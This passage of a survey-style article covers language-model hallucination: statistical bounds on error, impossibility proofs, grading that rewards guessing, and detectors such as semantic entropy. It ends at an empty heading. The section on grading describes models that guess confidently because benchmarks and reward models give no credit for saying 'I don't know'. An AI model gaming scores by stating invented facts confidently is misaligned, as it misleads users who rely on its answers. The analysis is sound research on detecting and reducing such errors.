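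With prompts, the threshold and the counts apply to the possible answers to each question. Suppose users ask about the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and the training distribution always gives a date. For 80 people, the model gives all its probability to the correct date. For the other 20, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels all of them invalid, including the 20 true ones. True statements make up half the test, and the model mislabels a fifth of them, so err_judge is 10%, which doubles to 20%. Each question has two valid answers, the date and "I don't know", so the next term is 2/364, or 0.5%. The model and the text both give 80% of their probability to answers above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 19.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

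The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. A falsehood above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the output error rate as to the test error rate. Below the threshold, the model's mistakes on the test are valid statements to which it assigns too little probability. If δ is small, the model gives statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the text does. Most of that total falls on falsehoods, because there are few valid statements and each one below the threshold has a low probability.

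Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up together would reduce the training penalty, and a flexible model can learn to make that adjustment. But a small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

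The inequality also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of". It therefore gives "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, and likewise "his mind", so across the two it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. The paper attributes an error in a modern model, DeepSeek-V3, to a similar weakness. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one.

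### How a model can avoid the bound

All of these bounds subtract miscalibration, δ, so they allow a poorly calibrated model to make fewer errors. In the example with 100 people, suppose the model says "I don't know" about the 20 birthdays it has not learned. It now makes no errors, but it puts 20% of its probability on an answer that never appears in the training text. This raises δ to 0.2, and the bound no longer requires any errors. In this framework, abstaining more often than the training text does counts as miscalibration.

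A miscalibrated model can still invent facts. If the model answered "January 1" for all 20 people, δ would again be about 0.2 and the bound would disappear, but the model would still be wrong about nearly all of them. Training on text in which people admit ignorance doesn't help much either, because that text records what its writers did not know, while the model needs to abstain on what the text leaves out.

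Both papers therefore reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's counterexample is a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text poorly.

Miao and Kearns tested the predicted trade-off between truth and calibration in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). In simulations with controlled training sets, the hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, raised both miscalibration and the KL divergence from the training distribution, and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The effect was largest when many facts appeared only once, and in those cases a model farther from its training text was more truthful.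 The experiment supports the theory in the kind of setting it assumes, but real training text repeats, overlaps and contradicts itself.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026) extends the framework to scientific discovery by language models. It notes that the bound is practical because simple counts from the training data can be used to estimate the hallucination rate. This works only if the model is well enough calibrated. Post-training can disturb calibration, so the estimate is more reliable for base models than for the chatbots people use.

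### What the impossibility proofs establish

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no model can avoid hallucination, calibrated or not. They represent the truth as a computable function f that gives one correct output for every input. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it differs from f on at least one input.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century. All the models in a given class, at every stage of training, can be listed and numbered, and so can the possible inputs. If f, the function that gives the correct outputs, is defined to differ from model 1 on input 1, from model 2 on input 2, and so on, then every model on the list is wrong on at least one input. A stronger construction makes f's output on input n differ from the outputs of models 1 through n. Model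 5, for example, is then wrong on input 5 and every later input, so it makes infinitely many errors.

The proof constructs the truth from the models' own outputs, so it shows that every model fails on some function. That function may be unrelated to birthdays, capitals or anything else people ask about. Xu and colleagues apply the result to real models, arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. They also list concrete tasks that need more computing time than current models have, such as writing out every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet. At length 50 there are more than a quadrillion strings. Failure on this task reflects a limit on computation, which is a different problem from inventing a dissertation title.

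A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs but very rarely wrong in use. Suppose users ask for input 1 half the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, input 3 an eighth of the time and so on, and a model is wrong on every input after the twentieth. Its error rate is about one in a million. If its users preferred later inputs, the same model could be wrong almost every time. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for the claim in its title in reply to such proofs. It adds that another impossibility proof, based on the halting problem in computer science, rests on essentially the same diagonal argument.

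Researchers disagree over the word "inevitable" partly because they treat abstention differently. Read literally, Xu and colleagues' definition counts "I don't know" as an error whenever the correct output is something else, although they remark that a model that never answers never hallucinates. OpenAI's researchers count "I don't know" as valid. Xu and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply to a model with access to external knowledge, such as a search engine or a database.

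### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers can teach a model to abstain during post-training, so pretraining statistics do not explain why finished chatbots still invent facts. OpenAI's explanation is that the most widely used tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average by guessing a date and zero by abstaining, so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Web search does not change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

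"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten prominent benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an answer that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts.

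A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0, then a model whose answer has probability c of being right can expect

score from answering = c − L × (1 − c)

This is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
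| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer only if surer than | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Teachers and exam boards have long used such penalties. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so a model can adjust to it, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests.

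*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the work, reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

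When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini moved slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. It now answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined, which raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

The same incentive can enter training directly through the reward model, the program that scores responses during reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the reward model scores confident, detailed answers higher than accurate ones, training shifts the language model toward detailed fabrications. Suppose a model gives a confident correct answer 30% of the time, gives a confident wrong answer 30% of the time and declines to answer 40% of the time, and the reward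 triples the weight of every confident answer. Under the reinforcement learning formula given earlier, correct and wrong answers each rise to 41%, and refusals fall to 18%.

It is less certain how much grading contributes to invention in practice. The mathematics establishes what a test rewards, but the claim that developers respond by building models that guess is an inference about how companies choose models and methods. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience indicates that a developer can produce a model that usually declines when it lacks the answer, even while most leaderboards rank models mainly by accuracy.

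### A test of stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated penalties would favor a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, then gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree and abstains otherwise. They ran four models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with a penalty of 1, stated |
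|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Each cell shows the result without the check, then the result with it. When the question stated no rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5.

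With the rules stated, the check improved every score. A model told to guess cannot abstain, so in that condition the researchers replaced the check with a prompt asking the model to pick the better of its two answers. The third column therefore shows results for a different method, which qualifies the gains in accuracy. The second column indicates that a penalty favors the check even when the question does not mention the penalty.

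Stating the penalty can raise a model's score even without the check, because the model can abstain on its own. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, though Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. The models still guessed too often. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users seldom specify how confident a model should be before it answers. Even when users do, it may not help. The prompt that produced three wrong birthdays for Kalai had asked for a date only if the model knew it.

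## Detecting invention by asking the same question repeatedly

A reader who saw the chatbot give three different titles for Kalai's dissertation could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the right one. Many detectors automate this check by asking a model the same question several times and using its own answers as the reference, so they need neither a database nor the correct answer.

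Manakul and colleagues published an early example, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), it samples several responses to a prompt and measures how much they contradict each sentence of the original response. It assumes that a model's claims stay consistent across samples unless the model invented them. One module of the later *SelfCheck-Eval* turns the samples into an explicit reference distribution by counting how often each word occurs in them. A response gets a high score if its words are rare in the samples.

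### How semantic entropy works

Counting different answers is harder than it looks, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. If ten samples all name Paris as the capital of France but no two use the same words, software that compares the exact text finds ten different answers. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it on a larger scale. The procedure has four steps:

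1. The software draws ten answers to the same question, changing only the random seed.
2. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model makes this judgment, reading both answers together with the question.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to one.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups.

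SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning. The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). If the developer does not reveal token probabilities, a discrete version replaces P(c) with the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a model answers the question about sotorasib's target ten times, and five answers name KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D and two name another protein. The groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, for a total of 1.03 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning would score zero, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30. The score applies to the question as a whole and does not identify the right answer, since it would be 1.03 whether the correct group had five members or two.

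Weighting the groups by token probabilities can change the entropy. If the wordings in the three groups have total probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.90 nats. Long sentences have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them. They acknowledge that this adjustment has little theoretical justification.

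The grouping can also wrongly separate answers that differ only in how specific they are. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The year does not imply the full date, so the software formed two groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Some questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The researchers withheld these passages because models given them made too few errors to study. For each question they also drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1, treated it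 as the model's best answer and marked it right or wrong.

Semantic entropy detected the wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. A method called P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and measures how likely the model thinks it is that the best one is true, reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

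These figures cover all wrong answers, including the consistent errors that Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their definition of confabulation. The researchers therefore treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well their method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because their method, which can detect only answers that vary, outperformed methods that can also detect other errors. That inference was reasonable for those models, but later work found that the mix of errors changes as models get larger.

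Longer texts need an extra step because a regenerated sentence in a biography may be about the person's family instead of their profession, and that difference doesn't show whether either sentence is true. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online, and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This gave a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

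### Fewer samples and combined scores

Semantic entropy is still a standard method, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, includes it. Its main practical drawback is the amount of computation, since every question needs ten answers and many comparisons between them.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, used Bayesian statistics to reduce the number of samples needed. Their method starts with a range of plausible distributions over meanings and updates it after every sample. Suppose a question has three possible answers and all distributions over them are equally plausible at first. The expected entropy is 0.83 nats after one answer and 0.47 after ten identical answers. The discrete version gives zero in both cases.

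The method also uses the probability of the exact text that the model produced, so even one sample is informative. For example, if that probability is 0.9, all other answers share the remaining 0.1, and with three possible answers, the entropy cannot exceed 0.39 nats. The method stops sampling once its estimate is precise enough, which leaves more samples for difficult questions. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC.

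Another way to use fewer samples is to disturb the answer once and see whether it changes. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, made the model begin a second answer with words such as "I am not sure but it could be". On one set of questions, GPT-3, now a very old model, kept 88% of its correct answers but only 45% of its wrong ones. Flagging every changed answer would therefore catch 55% of the errors and wrongly flag 12% of the correct answers. Openings that express certainty, such as "It must be", worked about as well, so the hedging does not seem to matter much.

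Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combined several measures of disagreement and set a limit on false alarms. They score a calibration set of questions that the model answers reliably, then compare each new question with that set. If nine of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new question, its p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 1%. With four measures and a false alarm limit of 10%, the method flags a question if one p-value is below about 1.2% or if all four are below about 4.8%, with intermediate thresholds for two and three. The combination performed more evenly across models and datasets than individual measures did. But all the measures depend on disagreement between samples, so none can detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

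### When the same wrong answer keeps coming back

A model that gives the same wrong year for the sinking of the Titanic in all ten samples has a semantic entropy of zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy measures how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning, not whether they are true. Low entropy would be reliable evidence of truth only if the training data matched the world and the model matched its training data, and neither is the case.

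Such errors are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave the same response in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on a set of general knowledge questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these errors affect detectors. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all matched its meaning. For each model and dataset, they built one test set with self-consistent errors and another with errors that varied. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers.

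| Detector | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets. Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best when errors varied between samples and usually the worst when they did not. It can do worse than guessing because a self-consistent error has lower entropy than some correct answers. If every such error and 90% of the correct answers score zero, and each tie counts as half a success, the AUROC is half of 90%, or 0.45.

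A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The overall AUROC would be 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. On this evidence, repeated sampling catches a smaller share of errors in larger models.

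The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right answer with probability 0.1. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 21%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to 83%. Some of the self-consistent errors in this study would probably have been inconsistent at a temperature of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used.

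False information in the prompt can also make a model consistently wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters questions with a correct passage, a passage containing plausible false information, or no passage, and sampled 15 answers in each condition. With the false passage, the models often answered wrongly nearly every time, including on questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and their uncertainty on those questions stayed low. AI systems that retrieve documents before answering face the same risk. Repeated sampling cannot reveal that a document is false if the model's answers follow it every time.

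In long responses, the model's own earlier text can have a similar effect. Once a biography has named an invented university, an invented degree from it may follow quite predictably. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. When a model made several invented claims in a row, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims than on the first, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. A detector that works well on single-sentence answers may therefore miss many of the inventions in a page of text.

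Researchers have proposed two remedies. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* trains the model to vary its answers more, so that uncertainty shows up in the samples. Tan and colleagues consult a second model instead of relying only on the original model's answers, because different models rarely repeat the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a classifier on Llama 3.1 70B's activations raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.83 to 0.88. When they used Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave zero weight to the original model's activations.

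### Asking in different words

Rewording a question changes the distribution from which a model's answers are drawn, whereas a new random seed only draws another answer from the same distribution. Even a model that always gives the same wrong answer to one wording may therefore answer another correctly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses rewording to test whether the correct answer ever appears.

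The researchers tested each question under 450 conditions, combining 30 paraphrases, three instructions to give only a short answer, and five decoding settings (greedy decoding and four sampling settings, with temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7). They wrote the paraphrases with the help of AI and checked that they gave no hints. A second version of the test has 600 conditions because it adds a fourth instruction: "If uncertain, say: I don't know."

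A question gets a label only if the model answers the original prompt incorrectly:

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one condition produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no condition produces the correct answer, and in at least one the model declines to answer or says that it may be wrong.
- **Confabulation:** every answer is wrong, and the model never expresses uncertainty.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but they do not count expressions of uncertainty.

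These labels measure something different from semantic entropy. Suppose a model names the wrong architect for a bridge, and a researcher then asks ten reworded versions of the question.

| Ten further answers | Semantic entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong name 10 times | 0 | Confabulation |
| 10 different wrong names | 2.30 | Confabulation |
| Same wrong name 8 times, right name twice | 0.50 | Semantic illusion |
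| Same wrong name 9 times, "I don't know" once | 0.33 | Expressed uncertainty |
| Same wrong name 8 times, right name once, "I don't know" once | 0.64 | Semantic illusion |

Confabulations have both the lowest and the highest entropy in this example. A single answer can also decide the label, so Kim and colleagues checked how stable the labels were. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed with those from all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8. Changing the sampling settings also had little effect on the labels. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in only 34% of comparisons, but its labels agreed in 85%. The researchers therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy decoding or a low temperature, which takes far less computation than running 450 conditions.

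Adding conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because later wrong answers don't erase a correct one. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the share of questions for which the model cannot access the knowledge. This assumes that correct answers come from knowledge, but some may come from luck. If a model guessed a birthday at random in each condition, ten guesses would include the right date 3% of the time, and 450 independent guesses would include it 71% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, ten guesses would almost always include the right answer. Luck is a smaller problem in this study because most of the questions have many possible wrong answers. For the typical semantic illusion, the model answered correctly in 13% to 17% of the wordings, much more often than random guessing would explain.

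### How researchers have mixed the categories

Kim and colleagues also reviewed 91 papers on text models, all those presented at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident error, while 40% counted any factual error. About 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but roughly three quarters of those had not tested whether rewording the question would fix the error.

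The researchers also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors before telling them about the new labels. All but one thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four had made the distinction in their own work. The sample is small, and researchers who care about definitions may have been more likely to respond. The audit is better evidence that many published detection scores combine different kinds of error, because it does not depend on who responded.

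### What the detectors flag

To see how much this matters, Kim and colleagues reran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, including SelfCheckGPT. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They gave each method only the original question, without the paraphrases or labels. Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty. Each cell in the table shows the result with answer-only instructions, followed by the result when the instructions also allow "I don't know".

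| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labelled questions | 36% → 4% | 62% → 64% | 2% → 32% |
| Average hallucination score | 0.54 → 0.42 | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.61 → 0.57 |
| Missed by the detectors | 34.2% → 50.4% | 35.6% → 35.9% | 22.9% → 30.8% |
| Corrected after detection | 3.9% → 2.2% | 29.5% → 30.4% | 0% → 0.4% |

The first row shows that the label depends strongly on the instructions. Adding one instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" removed about nine tenths of the confabulations, because the model then gave that answer to most of the questions it had confabulated on. A change in grading can similarly turn wrong guesses into refusals. A confabulation rate from this test is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the instructions the model received.

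The uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest scores to questions labeled as expressed uncertainty in both versions. Kim and colleagues see this as a failure, because a model that says it may be wrong is not hallucinating. That criticism is fair when the user has already seen the model express uncertainty, but a question gets this label if the model answers "I don't know" even once, in any condition. When the share of expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, nearly all the added questions were ones that the model had answered wrongly and without hedging under every answer-only instruction. A user who asked one of them in the original wording would probably have received a confident error, and a high score would have been a useful warning. In these cases the detectors seem to have picked up uncertainty that the model's answers did not express.

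The remaining confabulations are harder to detect. The model stated them confidently even when it could decline to answer, and the detectors missed 50.4% of them. This estimate is rough because the seven methods had a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points and only 4% of the labelled questions were in this category. Still, one would expect a low detection rate if the model's uncertainty does not show in its output. Methods that use activations detected confabulations better than methods that use the wording of the answer, which is a reason to examine the model's internal states.

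The difference in correction is clearer. With answer-only instructions, the methods corrected about 4% of the confabulations they detected and 30% of the semantic illusions, with standard deviations of only 7 to 8 points. Part of this gap follows from the definitions. A confabulation is a question the model answers wrongly in every tested wording, whereas rewording a typical semantic illusion once would produce the right answer about 15% of the time. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that do not use paraphrases. This shows that the label predicts more than the effect of rewording, but any method that relies on the model's existing knowledge should do better on questions the model has already answered correctly in some wording. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%.

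These results come from two small models answering short questions. They may not apply to the much larger models that most people use, which have learned more facts and in some cases decline to answer far more often. They also provide little evidence about long responses, where a question rarely has a single correct answer and the model may invent claims about things the user didn't ask about.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

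Kim and colleagues start with a wrong answer and look for a right one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues had earlier reached a similar result in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) by starting with questions that a model can answer and looking for a wrong answer. They asked each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They treated six correct answers as knowledge and six wrong answers as ignorance, and left out the few questions with mixed results.

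They then changed the prompt for the known questions. Some versions asked for accuracy, some imitated different kinds of user, and others included spelling mistakes or false answers to earlier questions. The models answered 4% to 24% of the known questions wrongly, most often when the prompt included false answers. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

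Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowing the answer, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors made from ignorance. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap. In practice, rewording a question may help when the model knows the answer, but otherwise the model needs a search tool or should decline to answer.

The two tests can classify the same question differently. If a model answers a question correctly in 10% of attempts, Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion as long as their test included at least one correct answer. Simhi and colleagues would label the same question as ignorance if all six of their attempts were wrong, which would happen 53% of the time if the attempts were independent. They also define "knowledge" more strictly, requiring six correct answers out of six.

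*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) later checked these labels with steering, which changes a model's activations without giving it new facts. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of those attributed to ignorance, a difference that supports the labels. The corrections in the second group suggest that six attempts had failed to reveal some of the model's knowledge, though some may have been lucky changes of answer.

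The study adds certainty as a separate dimension, which gives four kinds of error:

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the correct answer | Hesitation | Certainty misalignment |
| The model lacks the correct answer | Informed hedging | Uninformed guess |

Repeated sampling helps to separate the columns, and rewording helps to separate the rows. A detector based on disagreement is most misleading in cases of certainty misalignment, because the model appears sure of a wrong answer although it can produce the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that such errors occur across models and datasets. *HACK* found that some methods for reducing hallucinations worked well on average but failed disproportionately on these errors.

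Rewording a question can expose a confident error if the model has the correct answer, but not if it lacks that answer and gives the same wrong one to every version. A model that has learned that the Titanic sank in 1913 can be as consistent as one that has learned 1912, and only comparing their answers with an outside source can distinguish the two.

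## Scoring text by its distance from a reference distribution

Detectors based on repeated sampling compare a model's answers with one another. Other detectors compare an output with a different reference, such as earlier answers that a judge marked as correct, the model's predictions without a source document, or the user's prompt.

### The general recipe

A method of this kind requires four choices:

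1. A quantity to measure. It can be the next-token probabilities, their entropy, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings.
2. A reference distribution, which describes the values that the researcher regards as normal.
3. A distance between the new output and the reference.
4. A threshold beyond which the software flags the output.

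As with the combined measures of disagreement, the researcher can set the threshold to limit false alarms. For example, a threshold just above the scores of 95% of sound outputs will flag about 5% of similar sound outputs.

| | Entropy test | Removing the source | Prompt to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Entropy at each token | Next-token probabilities | Topics and embeddings of sentences |
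| Reference | Tokens from correct answers | The same model without the source | The prompt and its paraphrases |
| Distance | Position within the reference | Jensen–Shannon | Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein |
| Suspicious result | High | Low | High |

### Testing token entropies

A model often spreads its probability over more tokens when it lacks a fact. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, turned this tendency into a test that needs only one answer:

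1. The model answers a set of questions, and the software records the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position.
2. A judge, in this case another language model that has the correct answers, marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The software pools the token entropies from the right answers and computes their cumulative distribution. F₀(h) is the share of these tokens with an entropy of h or less.
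4. For a new answer, the software looks up the mean and the highest token entropy in this distribution and combines the two results.

score = √(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(highest entropy))

Suppose a model answers the Titanic question with "It sank in 1922". The entropies of the four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5 bits, so the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.5. If 70% of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.5 bits or less and 90% have 1.5 or less, the score is √(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.79. The score would be the same if the software had drawn 1912, because entropy is calculated from the distribution before the draw. A model that had firmly learned the wrong year would have an entropy close to zero at the last token and a much lower score.

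Villani and colleagues tested six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, on eight question sets. For each of the 80 combinations of model and question set, they compared the token entropies of right and wrong answers using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The two groups differed significantly in 72 combinations, but the median distance was only 0.10. When the researchers subtracted each group's mean, the groups differed significantly in all 80, so the distributions differ in shape as well as average.

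Detection was much weaker. The median AUROC was 0.653 for the entropy score and 0.652 for the average token entropy. A plain Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full distribution of a new answer's token entropies with the reference, is the most direct measure of distance but performed worst. It reached 0.555, slightly below the 0.562 from counting the answer's tokens. The entropy score works better than the plain test because it ignores most of the distribution's shape and rises only when entropy is high.

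The choice of reference also matters little. Replacing half of the reference tokens with tokens from wrong answers changed the median AUROC from 0.6531 to 0.6533. F₀ never decreases as entropy rises, whichever answers supply the reference. A different reference can therefore change how the formula weighs the mean against the maximum, but an answer that is higher on both will never score lower. Users therefore don't need reliable labels, but the method mainly measures high entropy and hardly compares answers with sound text.

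The researchers built the reference and calculated the AUROC from the same answers, so a lead of 0.001 over average entropy may not hold on new data. The score's practical advantage is that it did about as well as semantic entropy while needing one answer instead of ten. P(True), which uses the model's own rating of its answer, sometimes worked better still. For GPT-4o-mini, P(True) beat the entropy score on seven of the eight question sets, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.70 on biomedical questions. For Llama 2 13B, P(True) was close to guessing on the same questions.

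### Why a significant difference may not identify single answers

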